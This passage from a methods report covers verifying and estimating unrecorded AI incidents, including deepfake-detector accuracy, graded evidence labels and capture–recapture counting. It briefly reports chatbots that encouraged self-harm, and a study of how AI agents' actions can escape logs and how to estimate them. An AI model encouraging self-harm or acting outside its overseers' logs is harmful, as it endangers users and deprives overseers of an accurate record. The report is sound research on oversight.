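| Abuse helplines | Poor | Some | Good, if staff ask about AI | Poor | Poor |
| Household surveys | Poor | Some, if asked | Good, if asked | Poor | Some, if asked |
| Police and fraud reports | Some | Good, but AI often uncertain | Some | Poor | Poor |
| Long-term field interviews | Poor | Some | Some | Good | Some |
| Digital-rights groups | Some | Some | Some | Poor | Some |
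| Independent audits | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good, but very rare |
| Local radio | Some | Some | Poor | Poor | Some, untested |

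## Checking whether a report is true and whether AI was involved

A helpline call or a clip forwarded to a tipline is only a signal until somebody checks whether the event happened, whether an AI system was involved, and whether that system contributed to the harm. A report can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a market trader in Kano may really have lost money after a voice message that sounded like her brother, but a human mimic may have recorded it. A lender may use a scoring model but have refused a particular borrower over an old unpaid debt.

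The existing counts don't establish whether a report is true or whether AI was involved. AIM's language models classify the claims in news articles, and INTERPOL's 55 per cent reflects officials' impressions of how often AI plays a part. The operator's logs would often give a better answer, but an investigator in a place with weak reporting may have no logs, no cooperative vendor and no regulator that could compel the operator or vendor to help. Other evidence can still be useful, although nobody appears to have tested the methods below as a procedure for AI incidents.

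### Evidence without logs

It is usually easiest to establish whether the event happened. The trader's mobile-money receipt shows the amount, the time and the receiving account. An investigator can ask the brother separately whether he sent the message. Neighbours who know only what the trader told them add no independent evidence.

AI involvement is harder to establish. For the voice message, the best evidence is the original file on the phone that received it, since copying and re-recording remove traces that detection software needs. The brother's denial makes it unlikely that he sent the message, but the voice could be either cloned or imitated by a person. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) makes the same point about software, which may find no trace of AI in an impersonator's recording. Wojciak and anlen work at WITNESS, a human rights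 organisation whose forensic experts also compare suspect recordings with genuine speech by the same person. This works for a president with hours of speeches online but may not work for a trader's brother with only a few old voice notes.

To find out whether the lender used AI, an investigator can check material published for other reasons, such as the app's privacy notice, a vendor's list of customers or a job advertisement for a data scientist. A refusal that arrives three seconds after a midnight application is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI, because a simple rule that rejects everyone under 21 would be just as fast.

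To show that the system contributed to the harm, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 750 incidents in the AIID and accepts that nobody may ever be able to establish this. In the trader's case, it would help to know whether she had ignored text messages asking for money before the voice message persuaded her.

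For the lender, investigators could run a paired test. Suppose 20 pairs of volunteers apply for loans. The two people in each pair have similar incomes and repayment records, but only one lives in the suspect district. The lender gives both people the same decision in eight pairs. In 11 of the other 12, it refuses only the person from the suspect district. If the district made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. This would be strong evidence that the lender treats the district differently, but a prejudiced loan officer could produce the same pattern, so the investigators would still need separate evidence that a model made the decisions.

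A loss can be very well documented and still be a doubtful AI incident. Suppose an investigator is 95 per cent sure that the event happened, 70 per cent sure that AI was involved if it did, and 60 per cent sure that AI contributed to the harm if it was involved. Multiplying these probabilities gives only about a 40 per cent chance that the whole claim is true.

### How the WHO checks unofficial reports

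The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between states, give health agencies a formal procedure for checking rumours. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports from unofficial sources. Before acting on one, WHO must consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to obtain verification. It sends the request to the National IHR Focal Point, an office that every state must keep reachable at all times.

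Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply to or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information it has on the event. If the event might become an international emergency, the WHO offers to help assess it. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share its information with other states. Sharing was optional before an amendment that took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

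The Regulations define verification as information from the state itself that confirms the status of an event. Laboratory results from a charity would therefore not count, however good they were. *Event Surveillance* from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, likewise treats a risk assessment as incomplete until the member state has verified the event.

This arrangement works poorly when the government runs the AI system. In the Buenos Aires facial recognition case, a procedure like the WHO's would have required an incident database to ask the government to confirm that its own police had broken the rules. Health ministries also have reasons to hide outbreaks, but they usually did not cause them and may want outside help.

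Outbreaks also cross borders, so other countries give the WHO a second source. Article 9 requires states, as far as practicable, to tell the WHO about a health risk abroad within 24 hours of receiving evidence of it, if the risk shows up in imported or exported cases, disease carriers or contaminated goods. A neighbouring country can therefore expose an outbreak that a government has concealed, but it is unlikely to notice when another country's welfare algorithm wrongly cuts off a family's rations.

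The software itself may cross borders, however. If a vendor sells the same facial recognition system to three countries, an auditor who finds a fault in one country gives investigators a reason to check the other two. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to an imported case.

A second route for AI could start with the database's editors sending the operator a question and a fixed deadline. The deadline might be two weeks, because searching decision records takes longer than acknowledging a rumour of cholera. Meanwhile, the editors would approach a source independent of the operator, such as a court, an ombudsman, a university laboratory or a civil-society group with its own evidence. If the operator refused or did not reply, the editors would record that and continue. They should not treat silence as an admission, since a small lender may have nobody to answer the letter. Outsiders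 can verify a government system, as they did in Buenos Aires, but this does not seem to be routine at any AI database.

Some health agencies already record events before a government confirms them. The UK Health Security Agency's *Epidemic intelligence activities* describes how the agency's scientists log relevant reports of outbreaks abroad with a confidence rating based on the source. They look for official confirmation where possible, but log the report even if they don't find it.

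### Why one check is rarely enough

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when few signals are true. Suppose a monitoring programme receives 1,000 signals, of which 20 describe real AI incidents. Its check has 90 per cent sensitivity, so it passes 18 of the 20. The check's specificity, the share of false signals it rejects, is 95 per cent, so it also passes 49 of the 980 false ones. Only 18 of the 67 signals that pass are true, a positive predictive value of 27 per cent.

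A second check of equal quality raises this to 87 per cent, but only if the two checks' errors are independent.

| Stage | True signals left | False signals left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one check | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After a second, independent check | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| After a second check that repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 16.2 | 25.7 | 39% |

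The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a signal is true by 0.90 divided by 0.05, which is 18. The odds are 1 to 49 at the start, 18 to 49 after one check, and 324 to 49 after two.

The starting share of 2 per cent is invented, but it is not far from the 3.5 per cent of relevant signals that become new events in the monthly workflow WHO (2023) describes. The share for AI could be much higher or lower, depending mainly on how narrowly the programme defines its signals.

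The last row of the table covers checks that share a source. Suppose a police press release wrongly blames a cloned voice for a fraud. A newspaper in Lagos prints the claim, and an international broadcaster repeats it. An investigator who finds both stories has only one source, because both are wrong whenever the press release is. Two deepfake detectors trained on the same recordings may also make the same mistakes. If the second check repeated all of the first's errors, the share of true signals would stay at 27 per cent.

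Combining different kinds of evidence is therefore better than collecting more of one kind. When WITNESS's experts examined a supposed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, they had only a copy made by playing it on another device. A linguist who was a native Spanish speaker identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm it was genuine. Background noise that causes errors in software would not necessarily mislead a linguist in the same way.

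Two checks in a row also miss more true incidents than one. In the example, they reject 3.8 of the 20 on average, a serious loss in a region that already has few reports. Staff should probably keep the rejected signals and look at them again if a similar report arrives.

### How well software and people recognise fakes

Many investigators would check a suspicious voice recording or video with a deepfake detector. *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (WIRED, 2024) cites experts who said that these tools worked much worse on non-white faces, languages other than English and video from cheap phones. Local teams that sent material abroad for analysis could wait weeks for results. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support part of this account, but the pattern for language is less simple.

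Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, tested 11 voice-fake detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. On Swahili, the best detector caught 99.6 per cent of the fakes and the worst 0.2 per cent. The range in English was nearly as wide, from 93.3 down to 0.8 per cent. Borodin and colleagues write that several models degrade noticeably on languages with little training data, but for 10 of the 11 detectors, the average detection rate for those languages was slightly higher than the average for all languages.

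The high scores may be misleading because the test contained no genuine speech, so a detector that called every recording fake would have scored 100 per cent. The detector that did best on Swahili had wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of the genuine recordings in the data used to set its threshold. It might also flag genuine Swahili recordings as fake, but this test could not measure that.

Other studies find that the effect of language depends heavily on a detector's design and training. In *DeepFense* (2026), one family of models had an error rate of about 15 per cent on Swahili, while two others had about 2 per cent. When the models were trained on different data, German was the hardest language for all of them. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) reports a clearer disadvantage, as detectors trained mainly on English performed poorly on South-East Asian languages when the fakes came from a newer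 type of audio software. A fact-checker who needs a detector for Hausa should therefore test it on both genuine and fake Hausa recordings before relying on it.

The evidence on faces is thinner. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) measured how reliably detectors rank a fake video above a real one, where 50 per cent is chance. The largest gap between groups was 6.4 points, with 81.1 per cent for white participants and 74.7 per cent for everyone else, and most gaps were below four points. These gaps are smaller than the 2024 warnings suggested. But only 8.7 per cent of the 496 participants were Black and 3.6 per cent were Asian. If the test set, a fifth of the participants, had the same mix, it contained about nine Black and four Asian people, too few to rule out a large gap for either group. All the participants also spoke one of five European languages.

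Sharing a video on social media can make a fake much harder to detect. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) found that strong compression alone lowered detection scores by an average of 7.5 per cent. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, simulated more of the sharing process, using fake videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Models specially adapted for the task caught 46 per cent of the fakes before sharing and 1.4 per cent afterwards. Older types of detector performed close to chance even before sharing. Tiplines usually receive clips that have already circulated, so the results after sharing are more relevant to them.

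People are not reliable either. Human reviewers in the same study recognised 52.9 per cent of the fakes made with commercial video generators. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a listening test in which 1,768 volunteers in an online game correctly identified 71.2 per cent of fake English recordings and 64.1 per cent of real ones. In a similar study four years earlier, in 2021, participants recognised 72.7 per cent of the real ones. People have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. Other people may do better or worse than these volunteers.

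False alarms matter more than the detection rate when most clips are genuine. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), two of the image detectors caught similar shares of the fakes, but one wrongly flagged far more real pictures than the other. The table applies some of these results to 1,000 items, 20 of them fake.

| Check | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake |
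|---|---|---|---|
| People listening to English audio | 71% | 36% | 4% |
| AI-vs-Real, an image detector | 79% | 69% | 2% |
| Hive AI, a commercial image detector | 75% | 1% | 63% |

An ordinary listener's opinion is thus nearly useless for screening a large batch, but it becomes more useful once someone has narrowed the batch. If half of the remaining items were fake, two-thirds of the items listeners flagged would be fake.

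Since March 2023, WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has connected fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts, who examine clips that someone already doubts. WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36 per cent of the cases it analysed, because of factors such as compression or unrepresentative training data. Local teams had sent these difficult cases for help, so the figure probably overstates how often tools fail on ordinary clips.

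The experts' judgement was also limited when they did not know the local language, because they had to rely on the tools and could not spot the tools' mistakes. The tools were less accurate on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, which their training data lacked. In a Georgian court case against protesters, software flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle. The experts recognised these as ordinary edits. For Brazil's 2026 election, WITNESS set up its first regional force with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts, according to its *Reality Check*. A regional team should reduce the language problem and might shorten the wait, though no evaluation of it seems to exist yet.

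About a third of the cases people submit are genuine material that someone has wrongly called AI, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). In Ghana, a candidate for vice-president dismissed a genuine recording of one of his speeches as doctored. Wojciak and anlen write that proving a recording genuine is far harder than finding signs of manipulation. An incident database that accepts "it was a deepfake" from the person in the recording could help that person discredit real evidence.

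### Recording doubt instead of hiding it

Editors often have to enter a case before they know all the facts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the editor from facts that nobody can now obtain. For example, a lender may refuse to disclose how its model scored an applicant, though a court might compel it to, or it may never have kept the score. Editors should record which kind of fact is missing so that later investigators know which missing facts they might still obtain.

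Dates and numbers of victims can be just as uncertain. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities began using algorithms in the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors must also choose between recording one incident for the whole scandal and a separate one for each family. A range of dates and a minimum number of victims would be more accurate than a single date and a count of one, which would be misleadingly precise.

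Annotators using one classification scheme in the AIID mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They save the relevant passage from the news report and their reasons for the judgement, so later editors can upgrade or downgrade the entry. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with such annotations, about a quarter of the database. They also found that annotators using another scheme still disagreed after repeated work on the definitions, partly because of their different cultural and personal backgrounds. Two people, at least one of whom knows the region, should therefore label at least a sample of cases separately.

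Words such as "alleged" are a weaker solution because they don't distinguish well-supported claims from poorly supported ones. The AI Incident Database's *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South*, whose only source is a 2024 WIRED article, lists True Media and Reality Defender among the alleged developers of a system that harmed people in the Global South. The article mentions that True Media's tool successfully flagged fake pictures and that Reality Defender's may be too expensive for African researchers. It does not report that either tool failed. The general problem has decent support and the link to these two companies has almost none, but the entry uses the same "alleged" for both.

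Graded labels would work better if editors applied them separately to each part of the claim. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for graded labels. It sorts WITNESS's real cases into "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" and "inconsistent", the last for cases the experts could not resolve. Epidemiologists likewise counted suspected, probable and confirmed pertussis in Dara Malo. The following scheme for AI incidents is an untested proposal.

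| Label | The event happened | AI was involved | AI contributed to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | One account, or several from the same source | Someone suspects it | Someone suspects it |
| Probable | Two independent accounts, or one with a document | A document or one suitable technical test supports it | The timing and the victim's account fit, or outcomes show a pattern |
| Confirmed | Documents and independent witnesses agree | The operator admits it, a court finds it, or different kinds of test agree | Logs, an audit or a paired test shows that the outcome would have been different |

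Editors might label the trader's loss confirmed, AI involvement probable, and AI's contribution to the loss unverified. They would also need labels for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody can settle.

Anyone who counts incidents should publish the total for each label, because publishing only confirmed cases would make places without forensic laboratories or cooperative courts look safe.

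### When to publish, and how to protect the people who report

More people may lose money to the same fake voice while a report awaits confirmation, but publishing too early can damage an innocent company or spread panic. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, *B* the harm that a warning prevents if it is true, and *C* the harm that publication causes if it is false, then publishing is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

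The threshold depends on what the database publishes. A general warning that scammers may be imitating relatives' voices does little harm if it is wrong. If that harm is a fifth of the benefit of a correct warning, the threshold is 17 per cent. The signal in the earlier example meets it after a single check, which leaves a 27 per cent chance that the signal is true. Naming a lender as discriminatory could ruin it. If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a true one prevents, the threshold is 80 per cent, which requires the second independent check. These ratios of harm to benefit are invented, but they show why a database might publish a pattern early and the company's name much later.

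This calculation leaves out the danger to the person who made the report. Better evidence does not reduce that danger, and a police force may be angrier about a true report than a false one. In some countries, women who report intimate images risk prosecution under obscenity laws. Deepfakes have also targeted journalists. *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)*, by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), identifies at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted between December 2023 and December 2025, and RSF regards these as a small part of the total.

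The International Health Regulations are a poor model for protecting sources. When the WHO seeks verification of a report, it must make the information it received available to states, and it may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". For AI incidents, especially those that involve a government, the source should stay confidential unless there is a reason to disclose it.

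Removing a name is often not enough to hide someone's identity. In a town of 3,000 people, everyone may know which woman the police arrested after a camera system misidentified her. Editors can publish the region instead of the town and the quarter instead of the date, and keep the reporter's identity in a separate file that few people can open. They should avoid copying intimate images if a description is enough.

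Some checks can't be done without revealing who made the report. For example, a lender needs the applicant's name to look up a refused application. The applicant should decide whether to take that risk after hearing what could go wrong. If the applicant says no, the investigator can still look for other borrowers or run a paired test, though the case may have to stay at "unverified" or "probable" in the meantime.

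## Estimating unrecorded incidents from overlapping lists

If two organisations keep separate lists of the same kind of harm, researchers can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Checking whether reported scams were real can't reveal those that nobody reported. Biologists use this overlap method, called capture–recapture, to count fish, and other researchers have applied it to war deaths, drug use and modern slavery. Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents for any region.

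### The estimate from two lists

Suppose fact-checkers in one country log 60 deepfake scams in a year and a helpline logs 40. Twelve scams are on both lists, so the two organisations know of 88 between them.

If being on the fact-checkers' list does not change a scam's chance of being on the helpline's list, the helpline should catch the same share of the fact-checkers' scams as of all scams. It caught 12 of their 60, or a fifth. Its 40 scams should therefore also be about a fifth of the total, which makes the total 200 and leaves 112 that neither organisation recorded. With *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists, *m* for the overlap and *N* for the total:

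*m*/*a* = *b*/*N*, and therefore *N* = *ab*/*m*

This formula tends to run high when the overlap is small. Chapman's version corrects for that:

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

The estimate here is 191 scams, with a standard 95 per cent interval of roughly 117 to 265 that accounts only for chance.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. Suppose the fact-checkers start passing cases to the helpline, and the overlap rises to 24 while both lists stay the same length. The estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, although the number of scams has not changed. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) describe the same bias, in which the estimate is too low if appearing on one list makes a case more likely to appear on the next.

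Poor records can push the estimate up instead. If staff fail to match six of the 12 scams that appear on both lists, the estimate doubles to 400. False entries also raise it. If 30 of the fact-checkers' 60 scams did not involve AI, and none of those 30 was on the helpline's list, the correct estimate would be 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. Staff therefore have to verify the records before calculating the estimate.

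### Assumptions that AI incidents can break

The formula relies on five assumptions, and AI incidents can break all of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail for AI incidents | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same fixed set of incidents | A tipline opens for an election, while a helpline runs all year | Too high |
| Staff match records correctly | A fact-checker logs a video and a helpline logs its victim, with no name or number in common | Too high if they miss matches, too low if they merge different cases |
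| The lists are independent | A helpline sends callers to the police | Too low |
| Every incident has an equal chance of capture | A fake of a president reaches every list, and a fake of a schoolgirl reaches almost none | Too low |
| No incident has a zero chance of capture | Refused borrowers never learn that a model scored them | Leaves these incidents out |

Differences in coverage are probably the easiest to correct for. Van der Heijden and Cruyff (2020), in *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation*, describe ways to use lists that cover different but overlapping periods or regions.

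Dependence between lists is harder to deal with because it can be positive or negative. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, by the human rights data group HRDAG, describes victims who report to a charity but are very unlikely to report to the state. A woman who could face prosecution over a fabricated nude image might likewise call a helpline but avoid the police. The helpline and police lists would then overlap too little, making the estimate too high.

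Lists can also be related when the organisations share no information. Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022), in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, separate direct dependence between lists from dependence caused by unequal chances of capture. Suppose there are 200 scams, of which 50 are conspicuous and 150 are obscure. Each list independently catches 60 per cent of the conspicuous scams and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. On average, each list then has 45 scams, and 19.5 appear on both. The formula gives 104, about half the true number, because both lists draw mostly from the same 50 conspicuous scams.

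An analyst who can tell the two groups apart could estimate each separately. The estimates would be 30 × 30 / 18 = 50 for the conspicuous scams and 15 × 15 / 1.5 = 150 for the obscure ones, which add up to the correct total of 200. But in practice the obscure group's overlap would be only one or two scams, so its estimate would vary greatly from year to year.

Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that when the same cases are easy or hard to record on both lists, this cannot make a large-sample two-list estimate too high. The estimate is therefore useful as a minimum, provided that cases are matched well across the lists and being on one list does not make a case less likely to be on the other.

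No correction to the formula can account for incidents that had no chance of reaching the lists. An estimate of 200 scams covers only the kinds of scam that could have reached them, so it would not include the lender in Kano.

### What a third list adds

In the earlier case, the fact-checkers and the helpline share 24 scams, and the formula gives an estimate of 100. If there are really 200 scams, and the police have independently recorded 50 of them, the counts might look like this.

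| | On the police list | Not on the police list |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers and helpline | 6 | 18 |
| Fact-checkers only | 9 | 27 |
| Helpline only | 4 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | Unknown |

The police column has no gap, so it shows how closely the other two lists are related. The fact-checkers logged 15 of the 50 police cases and the helpline logged 10. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about three of these cases, but they share six. The odds ratio, a common measure of this relationship, is 1 for unrelated lists. Here it is (6 × 31)/(9 × 4), or about 5.2.

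If the same odds ratio applies to scams the police don't know about, the unknown number is 5.2 × 27 × 12 / 18, or about 93. Adding the 107 known scams gives 200, the right answer. Log-linear models, the usual tool for three or more lists, extend this reasoning by including a term for each pair of lists that seems to be related.

Going from one column to the other requires an assumption that the data can't test. If the odds ratio outside the police list were half as large, the unknown number would be about 47, and the seven known counts would be the same. Adding a fourth or fifth list changes which relationship the analyst has to assume, but the number of incidents missing from every list is still unknown. Binette and Steorts show that every such estimate needs an assumption of this kind.

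Adding more lists also only partly corrects for unequal chances of capture. In one of their models, where the lists miss about three-quarters of all cases, a three-list estimate is about half the true number when the chance of capture varies moderately between cases. Adding a third list to two reduces the error considerably, but going from three to six makes almost no difference.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) suggests a more modest approach and uses it to estimate the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels. The analyst states how strongly the lists could plausibly be related and reports the resulting range of totals. In the original example with 12 shared scams, odds ratios between 0.5 and 2 give totals from 144 to 312, before allowing for chance. This range is less precise than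 "about 200" but much easier to defend.

### Deaths in the central Mediterranean

The closest worked example to an AI incident database concerns people who died trying to cross the central Mediterranean. The International Organization for Migration's (IOM) Missing Migrants Project compiles these incidents from news and other reports. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses the project's 1,562 incidents from February 2014 to December 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing and were presumed dead.

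The project names the sources for each incident but does not keep separate lists, so Zens and Sigman sorted the sources into four types and treated each type as a list. For example, an entry that cited "IOM Libya, Lana News" went on both the UN list and the media list.

| Type of source | Share of recorded incidents it reported |
|---|---|
| UN and other intergovernmental bodies | 72% |
| Media | 30% |
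| Charities and other non-governmental groups | 17% |
| Government bodies, such as coast guards | 11% |

The model assumes that incidents fall into several hidden types, each with its own chance of appearing on each list and its own typical death toll. When a large fishing boat capsizes, several agencies may respond and report it. A rubber dinghy may sink unseen, and the deaths may become known only if survivors tell an aid worker. Within each type, the model treats the four lists as independent. For each summer and winter, it estimates how many incidents of each type are missing from all four lists, and then how many people died in them.

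The central estimate was 2,482 fatal incidents, with a 95 per cent interval of 2,170 to 2,952, so the project had recorded between 53 and 72 per cent of them. For deaths, the central estimate was 35,521 and the interval 31,922 to 41,413, so the records covered 62 to 81 per cent. Most of the unrecorded deaths probably occurred between 2014 and 2016.

Incidents with few deaths had a little over a 60 per cent chance of being reported, compared with about 75 per cent for large ones, so the records cover a larger share of deaths than of incidents. AI incidents probably follow the same pattern, with a scam that ruins one family less likely to appear on any list than one that robs thousands of people, but nobody has measured this.

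Zens and Sigman tried 12 combinations of lists and time periods and 243 alternative sets of starting assumptions, and most results stayed close to the main estimate. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on their modelling choices, but these checks can't test the assumption about the empty cell, which represents the cases that appear on no list.

The main caveat is that one organisation compiled all the sources. If the project's staff learned of a shipwreck from a UN office and did not look for a newspaper report, the incident would be missing from the media list even if a newspaper had covered it. The estimate also covers only incidents missing from this project's records, and another organisation with different methods could have missed a different number.

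Zens and Sigman argue that such missing labels would tend to make their estimate of unrecorded incidents too low, but the two-list formula suggests they would make it too high. In the scam example, suppose that six of the 12 shared scams each lost one of their two labels, three from each list. The lists would then have 57 and 37 entries and share six, and the estimate would rise from 200 to about 350. Their model is more complicated than this formula, and newspapers that repeat official statements would pull the estimate down, so it is unclear whether the result is too high or too low.

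A researcher could try the same design on the AIID. It averages about five reports per incident, so many incidents have several sources that could be sorted into local press, international press, official bodies and campaign groups. Missing labels would probably be a bigger problem, because volunteers submit whatever reports they find. AI incidents are also much harder to define than deaths at sea.

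### The dispute over modern slavery

The sharpest criticism of these methods comes from a dispute about modern slavery in the United Kingdom. In 2014 the government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims, when the police, charities and other organisations had identified 2,744. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

*On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) objects to how the researchers chose their model. The researchers had used significance tests to decide which pairs of lists were related, then calculated the margin of error as if they had known the related pairs in advance. One version, with five lists, gave an estimate of 11,313 victims and an interval of 9,889 to 13,063. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten pairs without testing, the estimate changed only slightly,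 to 11,233, but the interval widened to 6,155 to 20,761.

They also objected that the researchers had assumed, without explaining why, that there were no relationships among three or more lists. Two studies of the Netherlands in 2014 added to their doubts, because one estimated 14,026 to 23,874 victims and the other 7,040 to 8,450. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for counting victims of slavery.

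Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method against its critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). According to the critics' rejoinder, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), they stressed the value of estimating victim numbers in richer countries, which had no reliable estimates before. That is a good reason to want an estimate, but it does not answer the objection about the margin of error.

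Silverman (2020), who produced the British figure, answered that objection more directly in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*. He developed a new Bayesian method and found that it gave stable results on the examples he tried. But he acknowledged that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of fitting the data might select one of them.

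Binette and Steorts looked for cases where the true number was known. For example, local authorities had listed 94 potential victims in Britain, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. The researchers set the local authority list aside and tried to recover the total of 94 from the other lists' records of those 40 people. They ran similar tests on 11 datasets from three countries.

A log-linear method typically underestimated the true number by about 16 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained that number about 90 per cent of the time. A hidden-type method related to the one in the Mediterranean study was about 41 per cent too low, and its intervals contained the true number only 60 per cent of the time. The tests were small and probably too easy, because everyone in them had already come to some organisation's attention.

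They also found that a tiny change in the significance threshold widened the British interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. The evidence therefore supports the claim that there were many more victims than anyone had identified, but not the narrow range the government published. An article in Policing Insight on a later British review still ranks the method among the best available, alongside carefully designed surveys. Estimates of AI incidents would probably also have a fairly credible minimum and a very uncertain maximum.

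### A test against a known total

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing customer records. Theodoro used the method to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from every log. A separate program counted every action, so Theodoro could compare the estimate with the true number.

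Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and interrupted two of the logs at the same time. The third source was the system's final state, which shows the results of actions except those the agent later undid. To make the estimate, Theodoro merged the two logs into one list and compared it with the final state. The estimate's 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97 per cent). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90 per cent.

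When Theodoro used only the two logs that had failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs were missing many of the same actions, so their overlap made the record look nearly complete.

The estimate could also be wrong without any visible sign. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that could not be seen in the final state. The intervals were barely wider than before, but they contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time. Theodoro concluded that an estimate's reliability can be judged only by examining how the logs work, and set out six conditions. The right-hand column below adapts these conditions to AI incidents, an inference that has not been tested.

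| Condition for agent logs | Possible equivalent for AI incidents |
|---|---|
| No complete count is available | No regulator or company already has a full count that it could share |
| Records of the same action link exactly | The lists share a case number, phone number or payment account |
| At least two logs record every action individually, and no log loses a batch at once | At least two lists could record each kind of incident separately, and neither loses whole groups of cases |
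| One source is of a different kind | One list does not rely on news coverage |
| That source shows the actions the logs missed as well as it shows the rest | Bank records include unpublicised scams as often as publicised ones |
| The margin of error allows for losses in blocks | The range allows for a month when the helpline was closed |

The test involved one experimental setup and no serious attempt at concealment, so it does not show that the method works for fraud or abuse. It does show that two similar sources can be badly misleading, even when each has hundreds of accurate records.

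### Why the global databases are a poor pair

AIM and the AIID are the obvious lists to compare, but both rely mainly on news. Suppose a region has 100 AI incidents and English-language news covers 20 of them. The AIID records 12 of the 20, AIM records 15, and nine appear in both. The formula gives 12 × 15 / 9 = 20, which matches the number of incidents in the news but leaves out the other 80. Comparing the two databases would therefore probably underestimate the number of unrecorded incidents, most of all in places that the international press rarely covers.

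Mengesha and colleagues give a real example of how this could happen. They looked at American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM. They do not report how many were in both. If all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, the formula would give a total of six, implying that no cases were missing from the lists. Yet they estimate that chatbots responded this way in about 4 million American conversations that year. Most of those conversations may have had no lasting consequences, but it is very hard to believe that only six people were harmed.

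If an analyst matched the lists carelessly, using all 77 of AIM's original search results, and found the same three shared cases, the estimate would be 6 × 77 / 3 = 154, which is also wrong.

Adding the AIAAIC Repository would not help much, because it also relies on English-language reports. Matching entries would also be harder. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC and the AIID structure data differently and have slightly different scopes, so a controversy in one may not count as an incident in the other.

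The numbers for Africa are also too small for this method. The AIID has very roughly 70 African records, and dividing them by country, year and type of harm would leave overlaps of one or two cases, or none. The comparison of local newspapers with HealthMap had this problem, as the two sources had no events in common in Cameroon or Tanzania.

### Local lists that could work better

Comparing the lists of two fact-checking newsrooms in the same country, such as BOOM and Alt News in India, would be an easy first test. If 20 fakes appeared in both BOOM's 219 AI cases from 2025 and Alt News's 39, the estimated total would be 219 × 39 / 20, or about 427. Both newsrooms look for posts that are spreading widely, so this would be a minimum for the number of viral fakes and would not cover private ones. Nobody seems to have counted the actual overlap.

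Fraud is a more promising subject for a full study, because several organisations learn about it in different ways. A bank or mobile-money company hears from customers who lost money, fact-checkers see the public advertisement, and a police platform receives formal complaints. But if a bank asks customers for a police report before considering a refund, the bank and police lists will overlap for that reason alone. The analyst could merge those two lists and compare the result with the fact-checkers' list, much as Theodoro merged the two logs.

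The AIID should not serve as an extra list in such a study because its editors already scan African fact-checkers, so any overlap with the fact-checkers' lists would partly reflect copying.

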